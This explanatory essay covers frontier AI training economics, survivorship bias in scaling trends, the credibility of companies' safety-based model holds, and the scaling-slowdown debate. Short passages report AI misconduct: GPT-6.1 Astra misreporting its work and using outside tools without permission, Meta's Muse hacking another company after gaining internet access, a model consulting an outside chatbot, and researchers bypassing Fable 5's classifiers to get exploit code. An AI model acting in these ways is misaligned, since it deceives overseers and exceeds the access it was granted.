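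| Change to the estimate | Share of final runs |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| OpenAI spread research costs over three years instead of two | 8% |
| OpenAI never released GPT-4.5 (at $390 million) | about 2% |
| Share of computing done, not money spent, if other work used chips half as efficiently | about 17.5% |

The last row reflects a caveat in Denain and Wu's article that experiments waste more chip time than a long training run, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while engineers fix the jobs. The half is an invented figure, but it illustrates how final runs can make up a larger share of the computing than of the bill.

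The remainder also includes models that were unfinished or not yet released. Epoch AI's window closed at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two weeks later, so any 2024 spending on training it falls under "everything else", together with experiments and abandoned projects. But Epoch AI did count o3 because OpenAI previewed it in December, even though customers couldn't use it until April. Denain and Wu also left out models that companies trained and sold directly to customers without a public release, though they doubt that these change the result much.

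Comparison with other companies doesn't settle how much of the remainder is failure. MiniMax spent only $141 million on research and development compute over a year, and Z.ai $216 million. Companies that follow the leaders should be able to skip some experiments and spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax fits that idea, with 22.6 per cent going to final runs, but that share depends heavily on one family of video models. Without them, it falls to about 12 per cent, close to Z.ai's, although Denain and Wu treat that figure as a lower bound.

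The $4.5 billion would have been enough for eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5, but it must also have paid for all of OpenAI's experiments. Each run of that size needs tens of thousands of connected chips for months, and outsiders can see large data centers in satellite images, so many hidden runs in one year are unlikely. One or two are possible, and outsiders couldn't detect them from the spending figures. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and notes that other companies also spend more on experiments than on final runs.

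### A claim about OpenAI's pretraining

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) made a more specific claim in *TPUv7*, which SemiAnalysis published in November 2025. According to them, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the last new frontier model for which its leading researchers had completed a full-scale pretraining run that was both successful and "broadly deployed". Many readers would take this to mean that OpenAI's big runs had failed for eighteen months.

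A run has to meet every condition in SemiAnalysis's sentence to count. OpenAI completed GPT-4.5, which was a full-scale run by any standard, so SemiAnalysis must have thought it was either unsuccessful or not broadly deployed. The second is easier to defend, because the model never got past a short-lived preview in the API. GPT-5 reached far more people, but OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, so SemiAnalysis may not have regarded it as a new full-scale run.

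The claim is therefore compatible with several versions of events. OpenAI may have abandoned one or more large training runs after GPT-4.5, or it may have attempted none because post-training was a cheaper way to improve its products. It may also have finished a large model and kept it for internal use. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 supports the post-training explanation and doesn't assume a hidden failure.

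SemiAnalysis gave no source for the sentence, which appeared in an argument that Google's own chips, called TPUs, had passed a test that OpenAI had not. That contrast gave SemiAnalysis a reason to present OpenAI's record as unfavorably as possible. The claim is useful as a statement that no widely used successor to GPT-4o came from a larger pretraining run in that period, but it can't support an estimate of how many runs failed.

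### What Anthropic's share sale disclosed

A company has to disclose more when it sells shares to the public than when it talks to reporters. Denain and Wu called the filings required for such sales their best source on compute spending and hoped for more. Anthropic filed its registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October 2026, ahead of a planned Nasdaq listing.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. After allowing for free use of Claude, Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion, two-thirds of the total, went on training, research and internal use. A year earlier, that share was about half.

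If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of the $5.93 billion as final runs did at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, they cost between about $570 million and $1.3 billion. At least $4.6 billion would then have gone to everything else in six months, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its research and development compute in 2024. This is only an illustration, because the shares come from other companies and the $5.93 billion includes use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff.

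Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, according to Tom's Hardware. Its accounts aren't designed to show failed runs either, because it records the expense as capacity becomes available, and an hour of chip time costs the same whether the model it trains succeeds or is thrown away. A manufacturer that closes a factory may have to write off its value, but abandoning a model need not lead to a write-off.

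Anthropic's IPO filing revealed that the company had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month over security, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Outsiders could not otherwise have measured this delay. The table of slips excludes it because Anthropic had not publicly promised the model for a particular date.

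### Ten runs and six releases

Survivorship bias can distort a trend drawn from released models. In an invented example, a company carries out ten training runs, each with twice as much compute as the one before. It raises the target score by four points each time and releases only the models that reach their targets.

| Run | Compute | Target | Actual score | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 51 | Yes |
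| 2 | 2 | 54 | 54 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 58 | 59 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 62 | 57 | No |
| 5 | 16 | 66 | 66 | Yes |
| 6 | 32 | 70 | 64 | No |
| 7 | 64 | 74 | 75 | Yes |
| 8 | 128 | 78 | 70 | No |
| 9 | 256 | 82 | 82 | Yes |
| 10 | 512 | 86 | 76 | No |

An outsider who fits a straight line through the six released models finds a gain of 3.9 points for each doubling of compute, while a line through all ten runs gives 3.2. For an eleventh run, the outsider would predict a score of 90, which would also be the company's target. Someone with the company's own records would predict 83. The outsider's prediction matches the target because the outsider saw only the runs that met the company's targets.

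The outsider also sees six successes and no failures, although four runs in ten failed. The failures took up an even larger share of the compute. The released models used 343 of the 1,023 units, so two-thirds went into models that nobody outside the company ever saw.

Survivorship bias makes the trend too steep here because the failures happen among the larger runs and the shortfall grows from five points to ten. If failures were equally common at every size and always lowered the score by the same number of points, the outsider's line would be too high but would rise at about the right rate. An outsider can't tell from the released models which of these is happening. They can see that, after the third run, each released model uses four times as much compute as the previous release instead of twice as much, but they might easily read that as the company choosing to make bigger jumps.

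Real companies are less strict than the one in the example. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 although it had apparently hoped for a GPT-5, so the scores of a disappointing model did become public. Meta published Behemoth's size and some of its results. Claude 3.5 Opus and Arrakis have no public scores, so a dataset of model performance can't include them. The bias in real datasets is therefore probably smaller than in the example, but it is hard to say by how much without scores for the missing models.

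A company may also keep a good model to itself. If the company in the example had used run 9 only internally, the outsider's line would hardly change, rising 4.0 points per doubling. But the best public score would be 75, while the company already had a model that scored 82. The outsider would then overestimate how fast scores rise with compute and underestimate how far the company had got.

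## How far can a stated safety reason be trusted?

Anthropic and Meta never explained what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus and Llama 4 Behemoth, so outsiders had to rely largely on anonymous sources. In 2026 several companies said publicly that they had held models back for safety. Executives who make such statements know more about the decision than any reporter, but they also care how customers, investors and governments see it.

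### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of a US government order. The order applied export controls to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

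Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 is for the public and has strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after learning of their report.

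Anthropic complied but objected. In a June statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), it argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases. It later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit.

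The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after suspending it. By then the company had added a classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

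The reason for the suspension is well established because both sides acknowledged the order. It is less clear whether the danger justified the order. In its June statement, Anthropic could give only its "understanding" of what worried the government, and the comparison with weaker models also comes from Anthropic.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the launch was off. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both, according to Kanchwala's (2026) *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It also used outside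 tools and services without asking permission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding laziness, her term for giving up as soon as a task gets difficult. A more persistent model finishes more work but has more chances to do something the user did not authorise. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The *Journal* also reported that it was better at completing difficult tasks without human help, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). If so, OpenAI was not using safety to hide a model that was weak in every respect.

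OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The fault therefore probably arose in post-training, and the decision is not evidence that a large pretraining run failed.

OpenAI did not give reporters GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the standard it had missed. ITPro pointed out in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the company also did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the outcome a delay, while The Korea Times, in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), called it a cancellation. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models after one of them, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got answers from an outside chatbot.

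A model's tendency to misreport its own work is a commercial defect as well as a safety problem. Customers who can't trust a coding agent's account of its changes have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of using it. So OpenAI could have been sincere about safety and also expected the model to sell badly.

Mark Zuckerberg gave much less detail about a delay at Meta. In mid-September he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He also implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and the delay gave him a convenient example of a company managing the risk itself.

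A security incident could plausibly have caused the delay, though nothing public connects the two. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse AI had hacked another company during a security test after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta was also trying to catch up with its rivals after Llama 4, so a Muse model could have been late because it was not good enough.

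### Anthropic's three delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for legislation to slow AI development, described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily, and disclosed three delays.

- Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage in full.
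- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

News reports blurred the delay to pretraining with the pause in releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a release, but Amodei gave that figure only for pretraining. He tied the pause in releases to the classifiers, not to a date.

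He did not name any of the models. Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So outsiders can't tell which launches Anthropic moved or by how much.

Amodei was more specific about the pretraining delay, saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. Anthropic was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. Smaller-scale research continued. This may be the delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in its October share-sale filing.

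Readers of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what the delay meant. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. In that case Anthropic would lose little by pausing, because the chips would stay busy. Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic were using the public statement as cover, someone inside would probably expose it. RogerDearnaley thought the transfer of researchers was a real sacrifice. He also argued that a company that wants everyone to slow down, but won't stop alone, is behaving consistently.

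In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi supported much of the proposed legislation but complained that Amodei gave no reasons for his assertion that AI could be built safely.

### Reasons given afterwards

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Amodei chose to continue safety testing because he feared setting off a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. *TIME* estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected it was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

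Amodei gave a similar account at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said Anthropic had delayed Claude by "roughly six months" because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. The interviewer had just told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, and asked for examples to show otherwise.

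The story may well be true, but by then Amodei knew that ChatGPT had been a huge success, which made the sacrifice look larger than anyone could have known in 2022. Six months is also about how long OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4, so some of the delay may have been testing that Anthropic would have done anyway. Futurism accused Amodei of "mythologizing" the decision, in an article about Anthropic loosening its safety policy in 2026.

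Amodei made another such claim in October 2026, when he said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. The hold was partial, since approved organisations could use the model. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, who had listed actions he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's stated caution, including compute deals worth $500 billion and the looser policy. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that the safety decisions on Amodei's list had cost the company a lot, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them.

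### Why a company might prefer a safety reason

A company that admits its new model is weak gives investors reason to think it may have wasted its money, and gives customers reason to look elsewhere. Admitting that the model costs too much to run raises doubts about the business. A safety reason can instead imply that the model is so capable that the company has to be careful with it.

Safety can also bring direct benefits. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delays. The company had been listed for only eleven days, so the rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Some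 readers had already taken his September essay as marketing ahead of the share sale, while others thought it asked for far too little, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

But a safety reason can hurt the company that gives it, because opponents and regulators can use it against the company. After OpenAI joined the calls for a slowdown, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. Uthmeier argued that Sam Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said. The Fable 5 order showed how quickly a government can act on a reported weakness. Announcing one hold also makes it harder for a company to release a similar model later without explaining what changed.

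A company with a disappointing model may find it easier to say nothing than to invent a safety reason. Silence works best before outsiders know about the model, so a safety reason deserves more suspicion when the company has already missed a public date. OpenAI does not seem to have promised GPT-6.1 Astra publicly, which makes its explanation slightly more credible, though it gave that explanation only when the *Journal* was reporting the story.

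Some critics doubt the danger more than they doubt the companies' sincerity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks said that justified caution was turning into panic. If they are right, a company could give its true reason for holding a model back and still be making a mistake.

### Five checks

Outsiders can ask five questions about a stated safety reason.

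1. Is it specific? A named failure, such as misreporting completed work, gives users and former employees something to contradict.
2. Has the company published test results? Scores for the model and its predecessor would let others judge the size of the problem.
3. Was the hold costly? A company loses little by holding back a model that few people would have bought.
4. Have outsiders with access confirmed it? They can see whether the tests happened and whether the delay is real.
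5. Did the model later appear unchanged? If so, the company should be able to say what it learned in the meantime.

| Case | Specific? | Test results? | Costly? | Outside confirmation? | Later unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension | Yes, one bypass technique | Some, from Anthropic | Yes, 19 days without sales | Yes, for the order; partly for the risk | No, Anthropic added a classifier |
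| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, two failures | No scores | Probably, but GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale | None reported | Not known; OpenAI planned further training |
| Muse delay | No | None known | Unclear | None known | Not known |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Yes, security and alignment | None for the model, which did not exist | Probably | None reported | Does not apply yet |
| Anthropic's release pause and internal limits | Partly, models unnamed | None | Unclear | None reported | Impossible to check without names |
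| First Claude | Partly | None | Yes, in hindsight | None | Unclear |

A good answer to one of these questions can raise confidence in a company's explanation much more than a bad answer lowers it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that safety was the main reason for a hold. Suppose also that companies publish test results in 30 per cent of cases where safety was the main reason but only 5 per cent of other cases, because convincing results are hard to fake. Publication would then raise the probability to 86 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.35), while publishing nothing would lower it only to 42 per cent (0.70 ÷ 1.65). These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why OpenAI's failure to publish scores is weak evidence against its explanation.

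It is hard to judge a stated safety reason by how much the delay set the company back. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay could matter a great deal if its rivals kept going, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But only insiders know when Anthropic would otherwise have started, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Anthropic has let in outsiders who might be able to find out. CyberScoop reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access". According to thezvi, this access falls short of what the companies promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Still, METR had already used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators with that kind of access could confirm a gap in pretraining without revealing anything about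 the model. Anthropic has also discussed an unreleased model without naming it, calling it only "Model 2" in the section on unreleased models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it unchanged later that year. The original warning may have been exaggerated, or the company may have learned during the delay that the risk was smaller than it had feared.

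The benchmark group BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model returned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid': Fable 5 Returns*. Nobody has verified the result. BridgeMind blamed the new classifier, which sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. If that is right, the same underlying model could have produced both scores.

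## Did the cancellations of 2024 and 2025 foretell a slowdown?

Companies mostly didn't say why they held models back in 2024 and 2025, though they usually did in 2026. Commentators explained the earlier decisions by saying that making models bigger had stopped making them much better, and some also predicted that AI progress as a whole would slow. It didn't, but that alone doesn't show that larger pretraining runs were still worth their cost.

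### The claim in November 2024

According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Altman said in March 2024 that OpenAI's next model would improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In November The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, had brought a far smaller gain. The Algorithmic Bridge concluded that the scaling laws were breaking down and that reasoning models were the way around the problem.

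Gary Marcus had argued since 2022 that the gains from scaling would run out, and in *CONFIRMED* he took the report as proof. He predicted that rival companies would end up with much the same models, that price wars would keep revenue low, and that the financial bubble might burst quickly once investors noticed.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an early advocate of scaling, said that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*. His background made the remark more credible, though by then he was running a competitor to OpenAI.

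Bloomberg extended the reporting to three companies. Three people told it that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at many intellectual tasks. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, expected models to keep improving but doubted that the recent pace could last.

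Many readers found the timing more persuasive than any single report. In *The AI Wall*, Siegler was most interested that all the companies seemed to be hitting the same wall at once, though he expected the plateau to be temporary. Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* concluded only that very general and powerful AI might arrive later than its proponents expected.

Meta's delay of Behemoth revived the argument over a slowdown in May 2025. TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* quoted Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University as saying that progress was "quite small across all the labs, all the models". After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* described Orion as the failure that had convinced many in the industry that the scaling law wasn't a law.

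The claim that pretraining had stalled also reached policy debates. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that laws on frontier AI rely heavily on training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. If companies stopped scaling pretraining but kept improving their models by other means, such a threshold would miss some of the most capable systems. Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled, and that capabilities were still improving.

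### Which diminishing returns?

Scaling laws imply diminishing returns even for training runs that go to plan. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the writer Gwern therefore uses the phrase only for results worse than the known power laws predict.

Most of the reports didn't make this distinction. They compared Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3, for which OpenAI had increased compute much more. Bloomberg's source on Claude 3.5 Opus came closer to Gwern's meaning, though the remark could also refer to commercial expectations.

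Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, told Lex Fridman that the laws were "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on their continuing but was not certain. He had a commercial interest in optimism, since Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars that month. Casey Newton's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, in Platformer, noted this interest but suggested that many people at Anthropic would have been relieved by a slowdown and would have said so.

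### The replies at the time

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis rejected the idea of a slowdown. They claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected, and noted that Amazon was preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic and Meta was planning a two-gigawatt data center. They took this spending as a sign that the people with the best information still believed in scaling. It is weak evidence about pretraining, because the same chips can run reinforcement learning or serve customers.

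They also compared AI with computer processors. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept improving performance by putting several cores on a chip. Companies could likewise scale post-training, synthetic data and the time a model spends on each answer. In making this comparison, they conceded part of the sceptics' case, since clock speeds did stall.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same concession openly. In a post that Willison (2024) quoted that December, Clark wrote that the wall was real only in a "very narrow sense". Larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but developers could now also use compute while a model was answering. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1, gave an extreme example from poker, where letting a bot think for 20 seconds per hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger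 and training it for 100,000 times as long. Poker has clear rules and a clear winner, so this result is weak evidence about writing or general office work.

Others thought that companies hadn't yet scaled far enough to see much improvement. One forum commenter estimated in late 2024 that the disappointing models had used only two to four times as much compute as those already on sale. With the exponent from the first section, doubling compute closes about 10 per cent of the gap between a model's error and the floor, and quadrupling it closes about 19 per cent. The commenter expected a better test in late 2026, when gigawatt data centers would allow training runs about 60 times larger than those for the models on sale in late 2024. A run of that size would close about 47 per cent of the gap.

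Poor execution was the other common explanation, particularly for Behemoth. The analyst Mueller told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Meta had plenty of data, so either Transformers, the standard design for language models, were reaching their limits or Meta's management changes were slowing the company down.

### Had companies run out of data?

Most sceptics gave a lack of data as the reason scaling would stop at that point. Lee recalled that Sutskever had earlier told Dwarkesh Patel the data situation was "still quite good". By the end of 2024, though, Bloomberg's sources partly blamed Orion's weak coding on a shortage of code to train on.

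Companies still had unused text. Caputo cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, of which leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. Developers usually increase parameters and tokens in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. A run with ten times the compute therefore needs only about 3.2 times as many tokens, or 47 trillion. Using all 300 trillion would support about 400 times as much compute.

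The shortage was more likely one of quality. Patel and colleagues wrote that developers had used up sources such as textbooks and documentation, leaving mostly poorer text. A larger training run would then improve a model less than the scaling law predicts, because the prediction depends on the additional data being as good as the rest. A company can pay experts to write examples or generate them with a model, but both cost more than copying web pages, so even the data explanation is partly about cost.

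### What the scores did next

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the table below, the September 2024 to April 2025 scores come from Epoch AI's page on the index's trend, the September 2026 score from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the June and November 2026 scores from news and data sites.

| Date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
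| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The best score rose by 44 points in 29 months, or about 18 points a year (about 16 without the November jump). Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, asks whether that jump is a one-off and notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index. These scores come from several editions, so small differences between rows mean little.

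According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, seven months before the reports about Orion started the debate. Shwartz-Ziv's remark about small progress also fits badly with the index. The best score rose by 4.4 points, a rate of about 13 a year, in the four months between the releases of o1 and o3, and he spoke a month after o3 came out.

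METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours, so the latest figure is a lower bound, but the horizon had grown at least fifteenfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in little more than a year.

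FrontierMath scores are even clearer evidence that benchmarks did not stall. In December 2024 the best model solved 2 per cent of these research-level mathematics problems, and Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic saw a way to reach 80 per cent in the medium term. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Epoch AI's corrected set from the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

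Most of Marcus's commercial predictions did little better. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so demand for chips has not collapsed. OpenAI charged more for its new 2026 flagship than for the previous one, which is hard to reconcile with a price war. But he was right that the leaders would be close together. In September 2026, the top three models on Epoch AI's index were within four points of each other.

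### Why rising scores don't settle the question

Much of the gain came from using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. A company could improve its scores this way for years even while its pretraining runs disappointed. Sutskever's view in late 2025 was consistent with this. He said that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and was now over, and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform AI, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

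In Epoch AI's comparison of model types, the overall frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while conventional models, those without reasoning training, have improved by only 6. The sceptics were right that conventional models would improve much more slowly than the headline scores. But the comparison doesn't show that those models had hit a limit. If progress nearly doubled to 14 points a year in 2024, the earlier pace was about 7, so conventional models continued at close to their old rate.

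That rate is a poor measure of pretraining alone. Better data and post-training also improve conventional models, and companies may have neglected those models once reasoning worked better. Reasoning models also start out as pretrained models, so some of their apparent gain from reinforcement learning may come from better pretrained models.

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it completes the task 36 per cent of the time. If a larger pretrained model raises the success rate per step to 97 per cent, the completion rate rises to 54 per cent. A user who asks only short questions would barely notice the two-point difference, but a customer who gives the model long tasks might pay a lot for it. These figures are invented and real errors aren't independent, but they illustrate how a modest gain from pretraining could become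 worth buying once companies had trained models to do long tasks.

### Larger models at lower prices

If larger models were only temporarily uneconomic, companies would eventually have gone back to selling them, and by the middle of 2026 they seem to have done so. Anthropic placed its Mythos class above Opus, previously its largest size. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* lists Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in that class, at $10 to $50 per million tokens, presumably $10 for input and $50 for output. GPT-6 Astra costs the same, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

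| Model | Released | Output price per million tokens | Cheaper model from the same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $75 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $15 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $150 | GPT-4o, $10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $50 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $50 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $20 |

OpenAI priced GPT-4.5's output at 15 times GPT-4o's, but Astra's at only 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Customers need a much smaller improvement to justify Astra's premium. Claude Fable 5 also offered a clear advantage at work companies pay for. LeoDex reported that Fable 5 solved 80.3 per cent of software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-4.5, by contrast, had trailed a smaller Anthropic model at coding.

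The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, and that it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the coding index. A model that charges $50 per million tokens and needs 20,000 of them costs $1 per task, the same as one that charges $20 and needs 50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also saved time on a test of operating a computer, scoring 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so it had no long chains of thought to shorten and little scope to offset its price by using fewer tokens.

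None of this establishes that the 2026 models are larger than GPT-4.5, since prices are an unreliable guide to size. The best available check is how much cheaper it has become to run a model of a given size. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the computing power behind it grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work. If that rate held for the 18 months between GPT-4.5 and Astra, work per unit would have grown about 2.4 times, and OpenAI could have sold a model of GPT-4.5's size for about $64 per million output tokens at the same margin. Astra's price of $50 is thus consistent with a model nearly as large as GPT-4.5, or with a smaller one sold at a higher margin.

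The direct evidence on Astra's size is poor. The unofficial tracking page *GPT-6* dates Astra's pretraining to roughly January to July 2026 but offers its estimate of the parameter count only to institutional clients. If the dates are right, the run lasted at least as long as GPT-4.5's. The page doesn't give the number of chips OpenAI used.

Epoch AI had expected such a return to larger runs. It wrote in 2025 that training compute "could come back with a vengeance" because companies were still building data centers while training runs grew more slowly. It also warned that training compute is hard to define, because a company may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Even if OpenAI published a training compute figure for Astra, it might leave out the compute used for any larger model that wrote its training data.

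### Three readings of the missing models

| Reading | Evidence for | Evidence against | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling ended | Three companies reported to be disappointed at once; conventional models gain only 6 ECI points a year | GPT-4.5 scored roughly on trend; conventional models kept nearly their earlier pace; prices suggest larger models in 2026 | Poor |
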